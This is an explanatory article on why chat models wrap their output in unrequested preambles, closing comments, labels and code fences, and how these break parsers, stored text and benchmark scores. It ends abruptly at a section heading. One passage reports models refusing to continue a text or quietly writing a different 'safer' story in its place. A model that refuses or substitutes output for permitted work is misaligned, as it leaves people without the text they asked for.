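# Unrequested Preambles and Comments in Chat-Model Output: Why They Appear in Automated Text Processing and How to Filter Them

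## What extra text do chat models add, and what counts as an artifact?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude often add text that the user didn't ask for. When asked to correct a paragraph or translate a sentence, the model may introduce the result with a phrase like "Here is the corrected text:" and follow it with remarks on what it changed. People reading the reply in a chat window can easily skip these additions, but a program that stores or processes the reply keeps them unless someone has added a step to remove them.

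Libraries can encounter this extra text when they use chat models to clean up digitised books. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on passages from eighteenth-century English books that had been garbled by optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text. One passage contained the words "if the gneralfcope of it be not obvio',s". A typical reply from Meta's Llama models opened with "Here is the corrected text:", gave the passage, and then listed the repairs, including "gneralfcope" to "general scope". A program that saves the whole reply adds the opening sentence and the list to the book. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) describes a workflow for Spanish sources in which a program splits the scanned text into paragraphs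 and sends each one to the model separately, so an opening phrase could be added to every paragraph.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) puts 500 English words at about 670 tokens. A base model has learned only to continue text, so given the first half of a newspaper article, it writes more of the article. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer as an assistant in conversation. The prompt is the text that a person or program sends to the model, and a system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the rest of the conversation.

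Milička and colleagues had base and chat models continue 500-word samples. The base models needed only the sample, but the chat models also needed a system prompt that requested a long continuation. Without one, they tended to analyse the sample, summarise it or answer questions about it. Even with the system prompt, the chat models frequently began with a line such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style:".

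A pipeline is a chain of programs in which a model's output goes to the next step without a person reading it. Often the next step is a parser, a program that reads text by fixed rules and fails or misreads when the text breaks them. A friendly sentence that is courteous in a chat window can therefore be a defect in a pipeline. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented an early version of the company's rules for model behaviour, listed "Support the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use" among the defaults.

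The wanted text is the output that the task asked for. An artifact is anything else in the output that addresses a reader or wraps the wanted text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts and instructed them to output only the abstract. Some rewrites still opened with "Here is a rewritten version:" or ended with a word count. Nakajima and Mizuno call these passages "artifacts of the chat format".

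### Kinds of artifact

Artifacts differ in position and form. The table gives invented examples for a task in which a program sends a chat model one sentence to correct.

| Kind | Position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Before the wanted text | Sure! Here is your corrected sentence: |
| Closing comment | After the wanted text | I fixed two spelling mistakes. Would you like a more formal version? |
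| Inserted note | Inside the wanted text | The ship left Cadiz on the 4th [date hard to read in the source] of May. |
| Wrapper | Around the wanted text | Quotation marks that the original sentence did not have |
| Repeated label | At the head of the wanted text or of each part of it | Corrected sentence: |
| Leaked reasoning | Usually before the wanted text | The user wants only the spelling fixed, so I should leave the comma alone. |

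One task can produce several kinds of extra text. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which used models to draft summaries of hospital stays, reports both the preamble "Okay, here is the brief hospital course section for the patient:" and the bold label "BHC:", short for "brief hospital course". The label is redundant because the receiving program requested that section. Models add more labels when they offer more than one version. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), which covers rewriting existing text to train language models, includes a step that removes "Paraphrase:", "Toddler-friendly paraphrase:" and "Erudite paraphrase:".

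The most common wrapper in technical work is the code fence, a line of three backticks above and below a passage. It comes from Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, where it marks off computer code. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) asked nine models for Markdown documents. When the prompt didn't mention wrapping, the models put 37% of their replies inside a fence. Some wrappers follow no known notation. *Question* (2024), a comparison of models on question answering, found short answers that came with a made-up closing tag, the word ANSWER in square brackets. The tag resembled the marks that Llama models use internally to show where an instruction ends.

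A program cannot remove inserted notes by trimming the ends of a reply. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected persuasive essays from 14 models and found slots such as "[Your Name]", which the person sending the text is meant to fill in. Deleting a slot could leave a gap in the sentence, and the researchers put in a stand-in name instead. Some chat models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer and end it with a marker so that software can separate it from the answer. In three essays from the same collection, all by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the reasoning and its closing marker leaked into the reply.

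### A working test

A passage is an artifact if the task did not ask for it and it addresses whoever sent the request, comments on the requested text, or wraps that text. Addressing an essay's own readers does not make a passage an artifact.

Other definitions are wider. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*, examined 792,000 translations by 12 models and defined "translation noise" as any content in the output that is not part of the intended translation. They found 12 recurring patterns and sorted them into formatting noise, such as preambles, labels and code blocks, and content noise, such as explanations, alternative translations and text in the wrong language. This definition suits a translation benchmark, where one string is right and everything else is noise, but it groups a correct translation that has a preamble with a reply in the wrong language, and trimming can fix only the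 first. When the output is off-topic or in the wrong language, the benchmark treats an empty string as the correct extraction.

The test gives clear answers for most preambles and closing comments, so it is more useful to apply it to cases where people might disagree.

Requested text can begin with the same words as a typical preamble. If the task is to write a short story, the output might begin "Here is what my grandmother taught me: never lend a ladder." That sentence is part of the story, but one of the rules that Nakajima and Mizuno used would delete "Here is what my grandmother taught me:" because it removes any opening that begins with "Here is" and runs to a colon in the first line. The rule is reasonable for scientific abstracts, which hardly ever start that way.

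Whether an essay's title counts as an artifact depends on the task. Essays commonly have titles, so a request for an essay plausibly covers one. A request to correct an untitled essay does not, so a title the model adds there is an artifact. Clark and colleagues removed leading titles from both student and model essays so that they could compare the prose fairly. They also removed notes to the reader that a model had separated from its essay with a horizontal line, which, unlike the titles, were artifacts in the full sense.

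Translators' notes are harder to classify. One output in Qian and Scherrer's collection translated a mention of a "Funeral Concerto" and added that this was not a well-known piece and might refer to Tchaikovsky's Piano Concerto No. 1. If the task was to translate the sentence, the note is an artifact, since it comments on the translation and nobody requested it. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, studied eight models' entries in a 2024 translation competition and found that models added commentary mainly when the source was a short fragment with too little context. They call some of this "useful verbosity" and point out that existing evaluations give it no credit. A person choosing between two readings of an ambiguous phrase may well want the note, but it doesn't belong in a subtitle file. Since an artifact can still be useful, a pipeline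 can keep the note in a separate field.

Briakou and colleagues found several translations in 83% of the outputs with commentary, usually with hints about when each would fit. The hints and the label "Alternative translation:" are artifacts, but each alternative is itself a translation, and the test doesn't determine which one to keep. The pipeline in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* had the same problem with multiple paraphrases and kept one at random. Random selection is harmless when any paraphrase will do as training text, but when the right translation depends on context, it can keep one with the wrong meaning.

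It makes more sense to treat a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't translate this text" as a missing result than as an artifact. It meets the test for an artifact, since it addresses the reader and is not what the task asked for, but removing it leaves no text. Researchers who clean model output mostly treat refusals as missing results. Nakajima and Mizuno had a separate rule for discarding refusals (they found none), empty outputs and outputs cut short by the length limit, and applied their trimming rules only to what remained. Milička and colleagues stripped refusals and preambles together, but then left a sample out of the clean collection if too little text remained. They kept the original reply in an archive, where the refusal may still be informative.

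The same team kept the output from a less obvious kind of refusal, where a model wrote a different, apparently "safer" story instead of declining to continue a text. Under the test, such a story is not an artifact, because it neither addresses the person who sent the request nor comments on the requested text. It is a wrong answer to the task, and a filter for artifacts should not remove it.

### Faults that are not artifacts

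Invented facts appear inside the wanted text and read like the rest of it. If a model corrects a sentence about a shipwreck and adds a date that isn't in the source, nothing marks the date as the model's. Two raters compared 80 of the rewritten abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno with their originals and noted added interpretation as well as dropped details. Trimming openings and endings would fix neither problem. Invented continuations are a borderline case. Kanerva and colleagues found that models sometimes went on past the end of the passage and made up what came next. They group these continuations with preambles and comments as "overgeneration", which is sensible for their purpose because the same method removes them all. But unlike a comment, which is in an assistant's voice, a made-up continuation is in the voice of the old book.

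Over-editing means changing wanted text that the task left alone. The books that Kanerva and colleagues worked with use the long s, an old letter that looks much like an f, and the models replaced it with a modern s. The researchers decided to ignore this difference when measuring the character error rate (CER), which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a text, divided by the length of the correct text. OpenAI's GPT-4o reduced the CER of the English passages by 58.1% when the spelling difference was ignored and by 34.9% when it was counted. On Finnish newspapers, where the old texts have w for modern v, counting the difference turned an 11.9% improvement into a 10.1% deterioration. Cleaning up artifacts can also cause over-editing. When Qian and Scherrer used the model Aya Expanse to extract translations from noisy replies, it reworded about 40% of the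 translations that were already clean.

Output has malformed syntax when it breaks the rules of its notation, whether or not the user asked for that notation. Lee and Kang describe a case in which a user requests a Markdown tutorial with two pieces of Python code, and the model puts a code fence around the whole tutorial and another around each piece of code. In Markdown, a bare line of backticks closes the open fence if it is at least as long as the line that opened it. If every fence has three backticks, the line meant to end the first piece of code ends the outer fence instead, and the rest of the tutorial falls outside it. An outer fence of four backticks would have prevented this. The outer fence is an artifact if nobody asked for it, but its early closing is a syntax error either way. In other outputs, the model opens a fence and never closes it.

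### Loud and silent failures

An artifact can stop a pipeline or pass through it unnoticed. In *Get consistent, well-formatted Markdown/JSON outputs from LLMs*, derethor, a user of the automation tool n8n, reports both problems and complains of spending most of the time cleaning up model output. Requests for JSON, a strict notation for structured data, often came back with "Here is the JSON:" in front. No JSON document can begin with a capital H, so a standard parser rejects the reply at its first character. The error interrupts the work, but it shows the developer where to look, and nothing false gets stored.

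The same user's Markdown documents usually arrived inside a code fence. A fence is legal Markdown, so a program can save such a file without any error, but the page then displays the entire document as a block of raw code. Someone has to open the page to notice. The preamble in the corrected library book is even harder to notice, because "Here is the corrected text:" is good English and looks normal on the page. The artifact becomes part of the stored content without any warning. Lee and Kang measured a silent failure of syntax, in which a document's content passes their checks but its fences break the rules. It affected 38.0% of the complete replies to their main set of prompts, but a third of those prompts demanded an outer fence as a stress test, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use.

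Whether a failure is loud or silent often depends on the receiving program. Briakou and colleagues observed that some models returned an empty output where others explained their refusal. A program that checks for empty fields will catch the empty outputs but store the explanations as translations. Tolerant parsers also turn loud failures into silent ones. A program that takes the first number in a reply as the score will read "I checked 3 criteria. Score: 5" as a 3 without raising an error.

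## Why do chat models add text nobody asked for?

Most unrequested text appears because developers train chat models on conversations and the models write their replies one token at a time. The first words have the most influence on what follows. Once a model has written "Here" or "Sure", the most likely next words complete an introduction, and the requested text comes only after it.

### How the first token leads to a preamble

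Before a request reaches the model, software puts it into a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark which text comes from the system, the user and the assistant. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested language models on multiple-choice questions, giving base models a plain prompt and chat models the same prompt with these tokens added. The tokens differ between chat models.

Suppose a library's program sends the request "Correct the spelling: The ship lef Cadiz at dawn." The template labels this as a user's message and then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model therefore receives a conversation and continues it from the assistant's side, even though nobody is chatting.

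At the marker, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is everything that comes before the reply, including the template, and y₁ is the reply's first token. Each later factor depends on the tokens already written.

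The first token of a reply largely determines whether it has a preamble, and later tokens determine the preamble's wording. Suppose the model gives "Here" a probability of 0.60 as the first token, then "is" 0.95, "the" 0.80, "corrected" 0.90, "text" 0.70 and the colon 0.98. Multiplying these shows that about 28% of replies open with exactly "Here is the corrected text:". Most of the other replies that start with "Here" also contain a preamble, such as "Here's your corrected sentence:". If the first token is "The" instead, the most likely continuation is "ship left Cadiz at dawn", with no preamble.

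*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) splits each reply into its first token and the rest, as the formula does, and tests chat models on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653, while the twentieth most likely had 0.000013. When forced to start with the twentieth, the model still solved 85.41% of the problems, compared with 87.69% with the first, so its strong preference for one opener had little to do with getting the answer right.

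They also tested whether the first token steers the rest of the reply by removing it from every reply and comparing what remained. The remaining text varied more in meaning when the first token had been drawn evenly from the top twenty than in ordinary replies, although the model had written everything after that token in the usual way. The openers in this study were words such as "First", "Let" and "To", which begin a solution, so the figures don't show how often a model writes "Here is the corrected text:". However, the formula is the same for both kinds of reply, so it is reasonable to infer that the first token has a similar effect in text correction.

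The sampling temperature also matters. This setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the software picks a token, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. If "Here" has a probability of 0.45 and "The" has 0.55, the preamble never appears for that request, but it appears every time if a new model version swaps the two numbers. A small change in the model or the prompt can therefore cause a pipeline that added no preambles to add one to every paragraph. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy because it makes the corrected text more erratic. Kim and No found that even at a temperature of 2, the probability of the twentieth candidate for the first token rose only to about 0.0018.

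Closing comments come from a similar choice. After the last word of the wanted text, the model can either end its turn or write more. If the probability of ending the turn there is 0.7, about three in ten replies continue, perhaps with a list of changes or an offer of more help. This choice is separate from the one at the start of the reply, so a model can skip the preamble and still add a closing comment.

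### What training changes

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. They show the model example conversations and adjust it to make the example replies more probable. Training increases the sum of the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens, so a token in the opener counts as much as any other. If 30 of every 100 example replies to editing requests begin with "Here", a model that fits the examples well will start about 30% of its own replies to such requests that way.

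Researchers have compared base and chat models to see what such training changes. Several later studies build on a method from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), by Lin and colleagues. The tuned model writes a reply, and at each position the researchers give the base model the preceding text and check how highly it ranks the token the tuned model chose. A position counts as unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, and as shifted if it ranks the token below third.

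*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that base and tuned models choose nearly the same tokens at most positions. The differences are mainly in stylistic tokens, such as words that organise the discussion, and they fade as the reply gets longer. Preambles fit this pattern well. A base model may be unlikely to begin with "Here is the corrected text:", but once the reply contains those words, either model would naturally continue with the corrected text.

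Lin and colleagues also showed that much of the assistant style is already available in the base model. When they put three example exchanges before each request to the base model Mistral-7B, its replies received an average rating of 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. So fine-tuning may mostly make a familiar style the default, and the conversational layout can bring out some of that style without further training. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) found that examples in the prompt mostly affect the early tokens of the reply and the separator tokens just before it. The later tokens stay similar with or without examples.

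*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that the initial positions hold most of what alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) adds. In one example, opening with "To find" changed the style of the whole answer to an orderly series of steps. According to the study, this structure helps make correct answers more consistent, so some openers may be useful. Kim and No's result suggests that the particular word matters little once a model has had its chat training. There is less reason to expect a benefit for a spelling correction, since "Here is the corrected text:" does not work out any part of the correction.

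The comparison by Milička and colleagues also suggests that chat training is a cause of preambles, but the conditions were not identical because their chat models had an extra system prompt.

Later training stages can strengthen an opener further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the developers train the chat model to earn higher predicted scores. They usually also penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical treatment, the ideal result is

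new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the score of reply y and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that raters like a friendly introduction slightly more, so that a preamble adds 0.2 to the score of an otherwise equal reply, and that β is 0.1. The odds of a preamble then rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that used to write one in 10% of its replies would now do so in about 45%. A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

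The numbers above are invented, so they don't show whether raters have such a preference. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) was meant to guide the people who create RLHF data. It includes an example in which a user in a chat window asks for type labels to be added to a piece of code. The ideal reply opens with "Here's the modified code:" and ends with two notes about the code. A rater who followed this example would favour both a preamble and a closing comment. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, although parts of it came from existing RLHF documentation, so the example shows what the company considered a good chat reply but not how much it changed any model. Preambles can also appear without preference training, since they turn up in the output of a model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

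Kim and No measured a related effect in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the method they studied, the model writes a group of replies to each problem, and each reply receives credit or blame according to how its score compares with the group's average. Every token in a reply, including the opener, gets the same credit or blame. As training went on, the most likely first token became steadily more probable. Kim and No suggest that this happens because a common opener has more chances to appear in successful replies. This explanation seems incomplete, since a common opener also appears in more failed replies, and the credit and blame within a group add up to zero.

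Kim and No also compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B. The base version spread its probability over several first tokens, while the chat version put nearly all of it on one. This is roughly what you would expect if training creates fixed openers. But the chat version had been through several kinds of training, so, as they point out, the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

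### What the model cannot tell about its reader

Even a model that judged perfectly when a preamble is welcome would lack some of the information it needs, because the chat template records who wrote each message but usually not what will happen to the reply. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that in applications built on its API, the interface through which programs send requests, the model cannot know whether there is an end user apart from the developer, or how its output relates to what such a user sees.

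If a person and a program send the same words in the same template, the model receives identical tokens and computes identical probabilities, so it cannot write a preamble for the person and omit it for the program. Requests often contain clues, such as asking for JSON or for only the corrected text, that a program is more likely to read the output. The request "Correct the spelling" contains no such clue, and a developer who writes it may not realise that anything is missing.

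OpenAI's 2024 draft proposed supplying the missing information through a setting called "interactive", which developers could include in each message. By default it was true, and the model would use Markdown and a chatty style with clarifying questions. If a developer set it to false, the model would use minimal formatting and include only the requested content. For requests to translate, reformat or otherwise transform text, the draft told the model to follow the instructions "without comment" if a program would read the result. OpenAI said it was still building support for the setting.

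In the draft's examples, the right reply depended on the "interactive" setting. When a developer set it to false and asked for a short web form, the model was supposed to return only the form, without an opening "Sure!" or a code fence. Both were correct when the setting was true, and the bare form was then wrong. In the example with type labels, the code contained a likely bug. The ideal chat reply added the labels and warned about the bug, while the ideal reply for a program only added the labels, so the setting would have removed a useful comment.

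Not all of the draft's examples strictly followed its rule. In another example, a developer set "interactive" to false and asked for some Python code to be translated into JavaScript. The approved answer began with a code comment explaining which software would run the code. JavaScript ignores comments, so this one would not break anything, but the developer had not asked for it. A similar note at the top of a translated letter would be an artifact.

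By October 2025, the Model Spec no longer included the setting. The distinction remained, but developers had to express it in other ways. The model was supposed to assume it was talking to a person unless the request indicated otherwise, for example by including a JSON schema (a formal description of the fields the output must contain) or asking for "just the code, with no formatting". This guidance had the lowest level of authority in the document, so context alone could override it.

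The web form example changed as well. The developer now asked for "just the form, not the full HTML file, with no markdown formatting", and the correct reply contained only the form. But OpenAI noted that without the words "with no markdown formatting", the reply that began with "Sure!" would be the better one, even though the request would still include "just the form". A developer could easily read that phrase as a ban on any extra text, whereas the Model Spec treats it as a description of how much HTML to write.

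The 2025 version also permits extra text when the requested format leaves no room for an acceptable answer. If a user demands a YES or NO about a private person's phone number, the model should break the format and explain that it cannot answer. A pipeline that expects one of those two words will then receive a sentence, which is the intended behaviour.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance, and the model should now adapt its style to people's preferences. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Newsroom America's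 summary does not mention programmatic use, so it is unclear from the summary whether OpenAI kept the guideline on that subject.

Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. Guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override, so a developer's explicit request for bare output should still outrank a default chat style. The new text's greater emphasis on context could help when a request contains signs that it comes from an automated pipeline. It can do little for a single API call that contains one sentence to correct, with no earlier conversation and no description of the program.

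### Are artifacts inevitable?

Chat training alone does not explain how much conversational text a model adds. Chat models of similar age can differ sharply on the same task, as Llama and Gemma models did when Kanerva and colleagues had them correct old books. The difference probably comes from the particular examples and preferences each developer used in training, but comparing finished models cannot show which of these mattered.

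Training can also shift a model's choices in ways that have little to do with friendliness. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' token comparison to models trained for reasoning and found that many of the shifted tokens were "not merely stylistic markers" and were closely tied to calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions. Training on editing examples that contain only the edited text should make a model more likely to return only that text.

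OpenAI's own tests suggest that developers can improve the relevant behaviour. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe tested the company's models with 596 prompts that cover the text-based parts of the Model Spec. Another model graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a median grade of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the prompts and the later GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The gap was almost 30 percentage points in the "do the best work" section, which includes the guidance on programmatic use. One test prompt sets up an assistant that may output only a single haiku, so a reply with a preamble would fail.

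These results are only indirect evidence about preambles because the same section also covers other aspects of good work, and Guo and Wolfe do not report preambles separately. They also note that newer models have an advantage because the Model Spec changed after the older models were trained. Models that reason before answering generally did better than non-reasoning models from the same period. This may be because the reasoning can repeat the format requirement just before the visible reply begins, which would make the first token more likely to belong to the requested output. Guo and Wolfe's overall scores cannot confirm this.

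When software picks tokens at random from the model's full distribution, every token has some chance of appearing, however small. A model that adds a preamble to one reply in 1,000 would seem clean to someone who tried it on twenty paragraphs, but it would add about 100 preambles over a collection of 100,000. Always choosing the most likely token removes this randomness, but each paragraph is a different request, and for a few of them the most likely first token may still be "Here".

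## How often does it happen, and what does it damage?

If 2% of a model's replies contain an artifact, 100,000 calls produce about 2,000 affected outputs. The chance that a batch contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the rate per call and n is the number of calls. For p = 0.02 and n = 200, this comes to about 98%, and it passes 50% at only 35 calls. A library that sends a 200-paragraph book to the model one paragraph at a time would get a completely clean book back about once in 57 attempts.

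The formula assumes that artifacts occur independently and at the same rate in every reply, but real artifacts tend to cluster. Briakou and colleagues found commentary mainly on short fragments, so a list of headings could be full of notes while a novel has none. The estimate of 2,000 affected outputs holds despite clustering, but the 98% figure does not. At the extreme, 2% of batches would have an artifact in every reply and the rest would have none.

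If a developer checks 200 replies and finds no unrequested preambles or comments, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. At that rate, 100,000 calls would still produce 1,500 affected outputs. To rule out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, the developer would have to check about 3,000 replies and find none affected.

Retries help only when the program detects the failure, such as when the parser rejects a reply. If the program then repeats the request, a 2% failure rate falls to 0.04%, or about 40 replies in 100,000, provided that the second attempt is independent of the first. At temperature 0 it usually isn't, because the same request tends to produce the same reply.

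### Failure rates by model

Lee and Kang's finding that 37% of Markdown replies came inside a fence covers one kind of artifact. Many published rates are broader and include every reply from which a program failed to extract an answer.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, report rates of this broader kind for 36 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models answered questions from 15 test sets and had to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. A reply counted as a parsing failure if a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text, did not find that line. The prompt allowed any text before the line, so a preamble did not count as a failure.

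The table gives the percentage of parsing failures for eight of the models on four test sets. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, SQuAD-v2 has questions answered by quoting a passage, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and MATH has competition problems.

| Model | MMLU | SQuAD-v2 | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 38.6 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3 1B | 9.0 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
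| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 23.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

Larger models generally had fewer parsing failures, but Llama-3 70B was an exception on the MATH benchmark. Parsing failures lowered its accuracy by 71.5 percentage points, so roughly 71.5% of its replies were correct but had no line that the pattern could match. The 1B model had almost as many parsing failures but lost only 25.5 points, because most of its unparsed replies were wrong anyway.

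Most of these failures are probably not artifacts. In one example, Llama-3 1B correctly explained what the abbreviation ISA meant in a passage but left out the "Final answer:" line, so a filter that only deletes text could not repair the reply. On the hardest problems, some replies may also have reached the 2,048-token limit before the answer. The table therefore shows how unreliably some models follow an output format, which matters to anyone building a parser, but not how often they write preambles.

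Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, also counted all misses. They tested 13 open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and told the models to finish with "the answer is" followed by the full wording of the chosen option. The first extraction rule, which looked for that phrase, worked on 72.75% of replies from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, 83.75% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 91.82% from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For the other ten models, it worked on between 95.62% and 99.75%. The researchers read the two DeepSeek models' misses and found mainly formatting faults, such as missing spaces.

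If the first rule found nothing, a second accepted "Answer:", a third searched for the wording of any option, and a fourth took the last sentence of the reply. After all four, the failure rate was practically zero. Nearly every reply has a last sentence, so the low failure rate is weak evidence that the extracted text was the answer. The fourth rule handled 17.09% of the replies from the weaker DeepSeek model. If one of them had ended with "Let me know if you'd like more detail", the rule would have extracted that offer as the answer. A second program then picked whichever of the ten options was closest in meaning to the extracted sentence, so it would have returned an option even for that offer.

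The usual scoring program for MMLU-Pro, as Nowak and colleagues describe it, has a similar weakness. When its first two patterns find nothing, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the reply. A reply that gave its answer in an unexpected form and ended with "I hope this helps!" would count as choosing option I.

### Damage to benchmark scores

A correct answer can also be marked wrong after it has been successfully extracted. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B wrote a readable final line almost every time, yet pattern-based scoring underestimated its accuracy by 28.7 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses largely to wordy answers that follow the format but match the reference text poorly. They do not separate answers with added commentary from those that are just longer than the reference, so the share of losses caused by commentary is unknown.

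One of their examples clearly shows a wrapper. Falcon-3 7B correctly answered a geometry problem with 45, but put the number inside the command that draws a box around a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The pattern found the line, but the comparison program marked the boxed 45 as different from the plain 45 in the answer key.

These losses affected models unequally, so anyone using the ranking to choose a model would have been choosing partly on punctuation and phrasing. Qwen-3 32B lost an average of 23.8 points on the multiple-choice tests, nearly all of them after successful extraction, and dropped about 18 places among the 36 models. Gemma-3 4B kept its score and rose six places because other models fell.

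*BERT-as-a-Judge* proposes replacing the pattern with a small classifier of 210 million parameters. The classifier reads the question, the model's reply and the reference answer, then estimates the probability that the reply is correct. The researchers trained it on about a million examples labelled by a larger model, whose labels agreed with human judgements in 97.5% of 3,212 checks. The classifier judged 97.7% of replies to multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 88.8% for the pattern. The figures were 89.2% and 73.0% for questions about a passage, and 93.9% and 87.3% for mathematics.

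The researchers also tried to save computing time by using the classifier only when the pattern found no answer. Accuracy on questions about a passage rose only from 73.0% to 75.2%. In most of the remaining errors, the pattern had found something and the mistake came in the comparison that followed, so the classifier never ran.

The classifier works well for scoring, but it can't remove unrequested comments from a corrected book or a translated letter. It needs a reference answer, which such tasks lack, and it classifies the reply without marking which words to keep.

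Demanding a bare answer can also make it less accurate. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.6% to 43.1% when models had to respond with only the "Final answer:" line, because they could not work through the problem first. Correcting spelling takes much less reasoning, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller.

All of these models were open, and most were small. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for some of the strongest models available in summer 2026. The models were tested on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which secondary-school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. The automatic score combined exact matches with a measure of how many short character sequences the answer shared with the reference. The researchers scored the raw replies, then ran a light parser over them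 and scored them again.

| Model | Replies in the expected line format, raw | Score, raw | Score after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.9% | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.9% | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.3% | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.4% | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 14.3% | 2.5 | 10.6 |

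GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 each gained about 14 points from parsing, without any change to their reasoning. GLM-5.2 was far behind Kimi K2.6 before parsing and almost level with it afterwards. Gemma 4 31B fell from 23.3 to 23.2 in Sánchez and colleagues' table, although they write that parsing never lowered a score. With only 14 tasks, a fault in one or two replies can change a model's score substantially, so the size of each gain is less certain than the general pattern.

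The scoring was strict because it compared answers by position. If a reply to a ten-part question lacked one line near the top, every later answer moved up a place and counted as wrong. The faults named in the study were of several kinds, and only some of them were artifacts:

- Labels in front of individual answers were artifacts, since the prompt asked for one answer per line with no numbering.
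- Markdown symbols around an answer were wrappers, and the prompt had forbidden them too.
- A JSON list written on a single line was a permitted reply, since the prompt offered a JSON list as an alternative. The mismatch lay between the prompt and the scoring program.
- An empty answer was a missing result, and the parser could not repair it.

Sánchez and colleagues do not report how much each fault lowered scores, nor do they count preambles separately. The 14-point gains therefore measure the combined harm from all repairable format faults. The prompt requested the explanations that accompanied the answers, so those were not artifacts.

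On *Linguini*, an older collection of linguistics problems, parsing raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 19.4 to 43.7 and moved it from ninth place to third. The researchers had used this collection to develop their parser, so the gains may be inflated, and the results on the new olympiad problems are a fairer test.

In the accompanying open competition, teams had to run small models on a single graphics card within 30 minutes, and 34 of the 46 teams used regular expressions to extract answers. Among teams that tried both approaches, runs that retried or reformatted bad replies scored 1.40 points higher on average. Runs in which the model reasoned in writing first scored 1.55 points lower, partly because the reasoning made the answer harder to extract. Runs that asked for JSON scored 4.66 points lower. These are averages over different teams' programs, not controlled experiments, but they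 suggest that a stricter format does not necessarily improve results.

### Damage to stored and reused text

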